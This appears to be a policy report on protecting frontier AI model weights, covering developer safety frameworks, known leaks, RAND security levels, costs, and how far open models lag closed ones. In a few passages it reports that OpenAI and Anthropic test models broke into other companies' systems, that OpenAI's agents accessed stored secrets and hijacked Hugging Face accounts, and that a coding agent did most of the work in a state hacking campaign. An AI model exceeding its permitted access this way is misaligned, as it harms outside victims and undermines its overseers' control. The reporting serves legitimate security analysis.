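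Some developers have made their promises depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI announced its April 2025 framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, mentioned pausing deployment or development if the right protections weren't ready. The later versions present the security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that one company's security achieves little if others leave similar models exposed.

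Anthropic's promise has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 replaced this with narrower commitments. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary.

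Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors have weak security. This situation may be the most likely one, since Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, and its board and an independent trust would have to approve any decision that relied heavily on competitors' risks. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace of development.

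Critics see version 3 as a broken promise. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says it abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Both sides have a point, but the argument about careless competitors is stronger for misuse than for theft. If Anthropic has the best model, a thief who steals it gets the best model however other companies behave, so their weak security does not excuse weak security at Anthropic.

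In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Its policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. Mathur reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

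The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It also points out that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares began trading. False statements to investors carry legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. It is much harder to tell how much safer the delay made the weights, because Anthropic hasn't published the standard it wanted to meet.

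## Where developers stand: known leaks and outside assessments

Developers publish few details of their own security tests, so outsiders have to judge developers' security mostly from known failures and from assessments based on documents and interviews.

### Three leaks of model weights

In October 2022, three days after the writing service NovelAI launched an image generator, a data breach exposed its source code, and the model leaked too. In a takedown notice dated November 30, Anlatan (2022), the company behind NovelAI, asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a page that linked to the leaked files and 23 copies of that page. It was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model and development code.

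Anlatan kept the code in a private repository that this user had no permission to access, but it did not explain in its notice how the files got out. If an outsider logged in with a stolen password, the physical security keys that RAND requires at Level 2 might have stopped the theft. If an employee copied the files, the relevant controls start at Level 3.

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked without anyone needing to break in. Meta released it in February 2023 to approved researchers, who downloaded their own copies. Within days, the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to a letter from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate (2023)). The largest version had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 130 gigabytes, which a good home connection can download in a few hours.

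Better protection of Meta's own servers wouldn't have helped, because the copies were already elsewhere. Level 3 would have prevented this kind of leak by requiring researchers to use a permitted interface. The senators asked whether Meta had considered something similar, such as online access or a restricted environment on its own machines.

They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved. If 200 people each independently have a 1 percent chance of leaking a file, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. Vetting recipients more carefully lowers each person's chance of leaking it, but a company that hands out hundreds of copies has to vet extremely well to make a leak unlikely.

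The senators complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The following week, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans to let businesses use the model as well. The LLaMA leak is therefore weak evidence about how well Meta could guard a model it wanted to keep to itself.

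The third model to leak, Miqu, appeared on the message board 4chan in 2024. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it came from his company. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said it was an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

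The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely to make the file smaller. Even so, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most of users' first tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief can shrink the weights and still have a useful model.

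Miqu had 70 billion weights. At four bits each, a model of that size takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a USB stick. Under one of RAND's example limits for Level 3, 400 kilobytes an hour, copying it through an interface would take about ten years. But that limit would help only if it applied on the customer's machines or if Mistral kept the model on its own machines. Mistral had watermarked this version, but that didn't deter the employee.

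As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with this if a leak by someone authorized to have the file doesn't count as theft. The NovelAI case is harder to reconcile with it, although NovelAI was a small company that had adapted a public image model. None of the three cases involved a frontier developer's best closed model.

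### Breaches of other data

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, according to press reports summarised in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the details when ITPro published. The hacker reportedly didn't get training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker hadn't taken customers' or partners' data and seemed to have no government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, objected that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily.

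That objection is reasonable. A lone individual falls into one of RAND's two weakest classes of attacker, or the third-weakest if he is an insider. But a staff forum needs far less protection than the systems that hold the weights, so the breach is weak evidence of how secure those systems are. It was more serious for a company worried about its research ideas.

In its best-known leak, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026 because of a packaging error. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records this alongside Anthropic's separate complaint about distillation. Users copied the leaked code more than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedown requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times*. Days before the leak, another human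 error had revealed information about Mythos, a model Anthropic hadn't yet announced.

A packaging error is unlikely to publish terabytes of weights, since somebody would probably notice the size of the upload. Misconfigured storage, as in Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak, is a more realistic danger. The 8,000 copies also suggest that a developer could do little once its weights were public.

Outsiders later used Mythos itself, despite Anthropic's restrictions on access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that they relied on information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Mercor's hackers had got in through a compromised open source tool, LiteLLM. The outsiders could ask Mythos questions but didn't have a copy of its weights.

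The hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes from Mercor, the size of the hypothetical frontier model in the earlier examples. If that figure is right, a criminal group can move as much data as a frontier model's weights out of an ordinary company. A developer with a working limit on outbound data should be a much harder target.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also discovered that models they were testing had broken into other companies' systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The outbound controls on those test environments had clearly failed, although sending commands to attack another company involves far less data than sending out a set of weights.

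OpenAI's agents also got into some of the company's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords, keys and access tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). This breach is more troubling for the protection of weights than the attack on Hugging Face, because a human thief could use the same credentials.

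### What outside assessors have found

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, finds that security varies between developers and may not hold against sophisticated attackers, but it doesn't give a score. More than 100 experts contributed, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also read it, which gave the companies a chance to correct errors about themselves. However, the report synthesises published research, and its contributors didn't inspect any developer's systems.

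The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, is more pessimistic. Its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concludes that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The report draws on interviews and comments from 21 experts in computer and hardware security. Its summary page is undated, but its spending figures run to 2024.

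IAPS is particularly worried about weaknesses that no single company is responsible for fixing. For example, AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, but independent researchers can't easily check because manufacturers keep the designs secret. Some components come from China, where someone could tamper with them before delivery. Many new sites will be outside the West, partly because of energy and permitting problems, and IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable.

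The study covers only how companies plan, build and run data centres, not how they develop models, so a developer with excellent staff controls could still get a bad verdict on its data centres. Those controls would hardly matter to a state attacker, who needs only one weak route. "Not on track" is also a forecast about sites still being built, and companies could change course.

Asher Brass Gershovich, one of the study's two authors, also led RAND's 2026 work on protecting research know-how. This field has few specialists, and they often work together, so agreement between RAND and IAPS is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams.

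A third assessment, from December 2025, is much more precise, but it measures developers' published safety policies instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and explains each of the 780 scores. The grading was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

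Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 policies on each criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the gap comes from companies not making promises that at least one competitor has already made.

These percentages measure what companies committed to, not how secure the weights are. Stelling and colleagues didn't grade how good the commitments were or whether companies kept them, so a developer with strong security and a vague policy would score badly. They graded four areas, and weight security is only part of one of them, risk treatment, where the median was 21 percent.

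Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could at least check the security team's work on behalf of the board. This affects how far outsiders can trust those companies' claims. The scoring is partly subjective, and it rests on a risk management framework that one of the paper's co-authors, Siméon Campos, helped develop. Anthropic's 34 percent also predates its rewritten policy of February 2026, so it can't settle the dispute about whether that policy is weaker.

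Another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six domains. Stelling and colleagues note that it covers many practices outside the written frameworks. That breadth is useful for comparing companies' general attitude to safety, but better research or governance could raise a company's overall grade without making its weights harder to steal.

| Assessment | Date | Evidence | Result | What it can say about weights |
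|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Published research, with expert and company review | Security varies and may fail against sophisticated attackers | General judgement on the industry |
| IAPS | Undated, with figures to 2024 | Input from 21 experts | Not on track against advanced states | Sites and hardware only |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | 12 published policies | 8 to 34 percent, median 18 | Promises only |

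None of these assessments places a company on RAND's scale. RAND itself came closest in 2024, when it concluded that no developer could yet reach Level 5 with a system connected to the internet. Rinberg and colleagues describe their method, which looks for weights hidden in a model's answers, as a way of moving from Level 3 to Level 4, but they offer no evidence that any developer has reached Level 3.

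### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

Outsiders learned of all three leaked models because somebody put the files online. An intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret, and a competitor might too. A developer that discovered the theft would also have reasons to say nothing, such as protecting its reputation or not alerting the attacker.

If thieves had secretly copied five frontier models, and each theft independently had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 percent chance that the public had heard of none of them. If each theft had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, which seems more likely for thieves who want to publish the files or extort money, that chance would fall to about 1 in 3,000. The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that activists and criminals haven't been stealing frontier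 weights, but it is very little evidence about whether states have.

The public might not hear about a theft even if the developer detected it. According to IAPS, the law doesn't require most AI companies to report security incidents. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities about the 2023 breach, because it judged that the hacker was acting alone. That judgement may have been right, but intelligence agencies might have had information that OpenAI lacked.

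Detection is far from certain. In September 2026, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as May 13, two months before the main attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the activity said it seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in its August report, though they saw no evidence that the agents had broken in that early.

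OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged, and was committed to transparency. It has also acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The agents were OpenAI's own and ran on its own systems. A developer that missed them could well miss a foreign intelligence service, which would presumably take more care to hide.

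Developers can legitimately keep some security details secret, because publishing an exact limit on outbound data or a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers more than anyone else. But outsiders then can't tell whether a developer's defences are good or poor. Independent inspectors could see the details in confidence and publish only their conclusion.

### The range that fits the evidence

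The best-defended developers probably fall between Level 2 and Level 3. This is an inference from scattered evidence and could be too high or too low, particularly because most of these companies are secretive about their security.

Level 4 looks unlikely, since IAPS doesn't think even the new data centres are on course to withstand advanced state attackers. Hardware that meets more of RAND's conditions for confidential computing began shipping only in 2026. Anthropic aims for less than a full Level 3 in its ASL-3 standard.

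Some evidence also weighs against a rating much below Level 2. Anthropic has outside certifications and some Level 3 controls, such as two-party approval. No criminal group is known to have published a leading developer's closed model, though doing so would attract attention. Still, the accidental release of Claude Code and the unauthorized use of Mythos are the kind of lapse that even Level 2 is supposed to make rare. Neither incident exposed the weights, so they count against Anthropic's general discipline more than against its controls on the weights.

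For most other developers, the public evidence is too thin to say much more than "below Level 4". A low score from SaferAI could reflect poor security or just a short document.

This range may be out of date for some systems. The highly restricted clusters that Anthropic described in November 2026 are newer than any of these assessments and could be considerably better protected than the rest of the company. RAND published its detailed standard for Level 3 only in August. An auditor with access to a developer's systems could now test them against that standard and publish an overall result without revealing details that would help a thief.

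## What higher levels cost in money, time and productivity

RAND aimed to design a Level 3 standard that developers could introduce in six to 12 months, but the standard is too new for any developer to have shown that this is realistic. Estimates for the higher levels are even rougher, and there is no reliable public figure for the total cost of reaching any level. The total is hard to estimate partly because it includes slower research as well as spending on buildings, hardware and specialist staff.

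### Buildings and hardware

The only dollar figure for Level 5 comes from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), which proposes a national programme to reach that level. He says full-scale Level 5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, but he doesn't break the figure down or say how many sites it would cover.

An ordinary frontier data centre already costs that much. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site needs $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, and around two years to build. Most of Nevo's figure could therefore be what any large AI data centre costs, whatever its security. If security added 10 to 30 percent to the cost of a site like Abilene, the extra cost would be $3.2 billion to $9.6 billion. Both percentages are assumptions, because nobody has published a reliable estimate.

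Opening a data centre late is also expensive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. A site ten times as large would lose more than $5 billion if the cost grew in proportion. A developer that waited a year for a shielded building or a safer chip would bear much the same loss, although the estimate isn't about security.

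Confidential computing also slows the hardware. In the tests on a small Llama model, the slowdown was slightly under 7 percent. Making up for a 7 percent slowdown would take about 7.5 percent more chips.

### Specialist staff

At $500,000 per person, the 100-person security team in RAND's Level 4 would cost $50 million a year, which is less than 0.2 percent of the price of the Abilene site. Finding people with enough experience with state attackers is harder than paying them, and if several developers aimed for Level 4 at once, they would compete for the same few people.

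Thiergart said in her May 2025 talk that American security clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry. Many of the industry's technical staff aren't US citizens, and she thinks companies can't replace those in critical positions. She also expects it to be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

Some rules would affect employees' private lives. The levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for protecting research know-how include strict international travel policies at Level 4 and possibly on-site living quarters at Level 5. A company with such rules would presumably have to pay more to attract researchers, and might still lose some.

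### Why slower research is the most disputed cost

No reliable public figure exists for how much Level 4 or 5 would slow research. A developer's accounts show what it spends on buildings and salaries, but they don't show which experiments the restrictions prevented. To measure that loss, the developer would have to compare similar teams working with and without the restrictions. Anthropic built its prototype isolated environments for roughly this purpose, and a published result would be more useful than the current guesses.

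The experts RAND consulted gave very different estimates of how useful, necessary and costly the most disruptive measures would be. They agreed more about which measures each security level should include than about which ones contributed most to security. A company therefore can't easily tell which expensive measure it could drop to save money.

An average productivity loss can also understate how much a project slows down. Suppose a tenth of a company's researchers work directly with the weights and new rules halve their output, while everyone else loses 5 percent. The average loss is 9.5 percent, but if every new model has to wait for the first group, the whole project could run at half speed. Experts could therefore give very different estimates for the same rules, depending on whether they are thinking of the average or the bottleneck.

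Protecting research know-how would probably slow people down more than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at their Level 3 and to reshape how companies work at Levels 4 and 5. Ideas spread through conversations and documents, so the restrictions affect almost everyone's daily work. At Level 5, nobody may belong to more than one compartment, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Thiergart similarly warned that government-style compartmentalisation would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". A developer can avoid some of this slowdown by protecting its ideas less strictly than its weights, but the ideas are then easier to steal.

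### How many people need access

This dispute is sharpest over whether to cut access to the weights to the low tens of people, a question that split RAND's experts. If each person with access has an independent 0.2 percent chance of stealing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 4 percent with 20 people and 63 percent with 500. But a company that simply removed access for 480 of those 500 people would stop much of its research.

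RAND thinks permitted interfaces can ease this trade-off considerably. Suppose 20 people keep full access and the other 480 work through an interface. If a dishonest user has a 2 percent chance of getting the weights out through it, the yearly chance of theft is about 6 percent, close to the figure for 20 people alone, and all 500 can keep working. If half of all attempts through the interface succeed, the chance rises to 41 percent.

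These figures are invented, but they show why the experts could disagree about how many people should have access without disagreeing much about how far to trust them. An expert who trusts the interface has little reason to cut the number of users. Good interfaces still take work to build, and researchers lose time waiting for someone to approve new functions.

### What a developer can't buy late

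RAND generally advises companies to get one level working well before they invest in the next. It makes an exception for a company that has to climb several levels within a few years, which should start the slowest items while it is still finishing the lower levels. Four of these items matter most for Level 5:

- **Buildings.** IAPS says it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start than to add it later, and that some features can't be added at all.
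- **Accelerator features.** The manufacturer has to include them before tapeout, the point at which it sends the finished chip design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer can't gain influence over a chip's design retroactively, so one who asks too late has to wait for a later generation.
- **Supply chains.** Tracing parts and finding trustworthy suppliers is slow. Thiergart said there wasn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so developers would need other controls to make up for foreign parts.
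- **Vetted staff.** A company has to write its screening rules, resolve the legal problems and check each person before it can fill the most sensitive jobs.

The timeline below is for a developer that has finished Level 2 and wants to be able to operate at Level 5. In 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were around that starting point.

| Month | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
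| 0 | Choose a site, negotiate with chip makers, start vetting staff, begin Level 3 | RAND's advice to start slow items early |
| 6 to 12 | Finish Level 3 | RAND's design aim |
| 24 | Finish the building and decide to activate Level 5 | Abilene's construction time, assuming that chips, suppliers and staff are also ready |
| 30 | Operate at Level 5 | The six-month goal of Thiergart and colleagues |

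A developer that started in January 2027 would be ready in July 2029, within the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. That date is optimistic, because a shielded building will probably take longer to build than an ordinary one. If suitable chips took four years to arrive, the developer would not be ready until July 2031.

The six months for activation therefore cover only the last step, for a company that has already spent years preparing and paid for most of the buildings and hardware. The target date is also later now. In May 2025, Thiergart wanted Level 5 to be possible within three years, or by May 2028. The draft published in March 2026 allows until the end of 2029.

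### A national sprint

Nevo wants the American government to lead much of this preparation over two to three years. It would first study whether existing sites could be converted, what a new one would require and who has the legal authority to build it. Small pilot sites would come next, running finished models but not training them. These would test the technology and give staff practice. They could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection.

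The full-scale data centres would follow. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also proposes public research into safer software and hardware, and help with screening staff. Every three months, government hackers would use zero-days, physical intrusion and employees' credentials to attack important AI systems.

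The schedule looks too short for the whole plan. If the study took six months, the pilots a year and construction two years, the plan would take three and a half years. Starting construction before the pilots finished would save time, but the builders might then repeat mistakes the pilots were meant to reveal.

Nevo argues that the sprint would give the country the tools for Level 5 without requiring it to use them all immediately, so preparing them wouldn't slow AI research. That seems right about research, but the tools would still cost money and occupy scarce specialists even if unused. They would also protect the weights only if someone decided to use them before a theft.

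### Lost months against a stolen lead

A slowdown is easier to judge beside the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose a developer is ahead of a rival, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of stealing its weights at the end of two years. Strong security cuts the chance to 10 percent but slows the developer's research throughout. A theft wipes out whatever lead remains. The table gives the average lead left after two years:

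| Choice | Months of research lost | Starting lead of 3 months | Starting lead of 6 months | Starting lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added security | 0 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Security with a 5% slowdown | 1.2 | 1.6 months | 4.3 months | 9.7 months |
| Security with a 10% slowdown | 2.4 | 0.5 months | 3.2 months | 8.6 months |
| Security with a 25% slowdown | 6 | Rival 3 months ahead | None | 5.4 months |

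Security is worthwhile even at a 10 percent slowdown with a 12-month lead, but with a three-month lead the same slowdown outweighs the risk of theft. Dario Amodei has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, which suggests that shorter leads are more realistic among them.

The table probably overstates the developer's loss from a theft, because the thief doesn't learn from stolen weights how to train the next model. It also leaves out harm to anyone else. If criminals misused the stolen model, the public would suffer even if the developer kept its lead. A choice that looks sensible for the developer could therefore be bad for everyone else.

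### Why no company wants to go first

Nevo gives two reasons companies would spend too little on security. One is competition, since a company that invests heavily falls behind unless the other leaders do the same. The other is that much of the damage falls on outsiders. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't reduce the company's peacetime profits. IAPS expects companies to underinvest for the same reason.

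The argument that security puts a developer behind its competitors is strongest for measures that slow research. If every American developer accepted the same 10 percent slowdown, none would lose ground to another, though all would lose ground to foreign developers that didn't. The argument is a much weaker excuse for not hiring a security team, which costs a tiny fraction of a data centre's price, or for not discussing security features with chip makers. Those steps hardly slow research, and skipping them can cause years of delay later.

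Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that move first by tying cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to a security level. The exemptions may be worth more, because in Carnegie Endowment's model the time it takes to get a data centre running matters most, while energy prices and tax incentives are secondary. If an exemption let a 100-megawatt site open a year earlier, the gain could exceed $500 million, which would pay for a lot of security.

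IAPS proposes a security standard for AI data centres, which would let companies prove the quality of their protection to customers, investors and insurers. It also wants public money for neglected research, such as hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks. Mandatory rules would go further by also binding competitors, though a country's companies would still compete with foreign developers that don't have to follow its rules. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce their own mandatory rules.

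## How much protection a given model needs, and by when

Level 5 costs too much and takes too long to apply to every model, so a developer has to decide which models need it. The decision depends on what a thief would gain beyond what free models already offer, how long free models would take to catch up, and who would want the stolen model in the meantime.

Suppose a stolen model would let criminals do an extra $100 million of damage a month until a free model matched it. If a free model takes four months to catch up, the theft costs $400 million, and security that cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent is worth $160 million. If catching up takes a year, the same security is worth $480 million. These figures are invented, and damage from a biological weapon wouldn't arrive in steady monthly amounts.

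RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, so the likely thief determines the level a model needs. A model that mainly attracts criminals needs Level 3. If a leading cyber power would spend years and up to $1 billion to steal the model, it needs Level 5.

### Three kinds of model

A thief gains very little by stealing a model that is no better than the best one anyone can download for free. Level 1 or 2 should be enough for such a model, and the reasons to protect it at all are mostly commercial, unless the developer trained it on confidential data. Closed models tend to join this group as free ones improve, so a developer can eventually move them out of its most expensive protection. Before moving a model, the developer should check each dangerous ability separately, because a free model may write equally good essays and still know much less about pathogens.

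Help with biological weapons is worth most to small groups without their own experts, which suggests that models offering it need Level 3 protection. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60 percent on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. Answering questions is a long way from making a weapon, but a developer can't safely wait for proof that somebody has made one.

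A model with cyber ability attracts a wider range of thieves, because both criminals and states break into computers. Level 3 should protect it from criminals, but a developer worried about espionage would want Level 4.

Even a few months' lead over attackers can help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). If somebody had stolen the model in April, attackers could have looked for the same bugs while Mozilla was still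 fixing them.

A model that could automate AI research needs the strongest protection, because a thief could use it to build its successor. The thief might keep an advantage even after free models had caught up with the stolen one. But automated research needs a lot of computing power, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, or about seven times as much. By either estimate, a Chinese thief could run far fewer automated researchers than an American developer, so the theft would narrow the American lead without necessarily ending it.

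Others besides the leading cyber powers may be interested in a frontier developer's secrets. The OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden audio recorder often spoke with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. This doesn't show that any government sought the weights.

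### How far behind the free models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index. The average gap on that index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Barry later tested GLM-5.2's successor for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, from Lyptus Research.

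| Source | Ability tested | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber task | Open models in general | 5.7 months |

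The table omits V4-Pro's lag on long attacks because AISI gave no exact figure. On AISI's main simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier when it came out. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore somewhat understates V4-Pro's lag.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Lyptus Research measured cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and found that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lag closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so they can complete tasks about half as long.

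The difference is even larger on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same results.

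A thief's lead would probably be longer than the table implies, for two reasons. First, the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though its data are imperfect. Second, the lags are measured between releases, and a thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased model. If the developer uses its best model internally for three months before release, a four-month lag becomes a seven-month lead.

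### Whether a short lag makes guarding pointless

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, drew the most reassuring conclusion from the short lag. He argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached similar abilities and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little evidence that much had changed.

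A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects an expensive period of repair. His original test was also slightly biased against the case for guarding weights, because defenders had used the five months before GLM-5.3 to fix many of the flaws that a thief would have exploited in April.

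Another reading is that free models catch up fastest where the danger is least. AISI's results fit this, with GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. Z.ai's published figures for GLM-5.3 fit it too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building working attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November the testing company Vals compared DeepSeek with an OpenAI model available only to approved users. DeepSeek completed 73 percent of the goals overall and OpenAI's model 81 percent, but the gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's model 27.

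This evidence is fairly consistent but covers only cyber ability. AISI says its comparison on long attacks is weaker than the one on short tasks because it used fewer simulations, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biological weapons or automated research, the two areas where it would matter most.

Both readings compare one stolen model with one free model, but a thief with lasting access to a developer's network can also take later models. Even if free models caught up with each one within months, the thief would always have a frontier model. The short lag is therefore a good reason to guard an old model less strictly, but not to leave the company's systems exposed.

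The lag may also be short partly because competitors can already copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training on its outputs (distillation). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies say China-based companies are systematically distilling American frontier models. Developers are making this harder. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover models' hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. Their success rate fell from 54 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If such defences work in practice, the lag could grow, and stealing the weights would become more attractive.

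### How AI changes attackers and defenders

RAND's classes of attacker are based on the assumption that skill is expensive, and AI is making it cheaper. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none of it 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. By July, AISI and CAISI found that the strongest closed models could finish a different simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts. That attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a real campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

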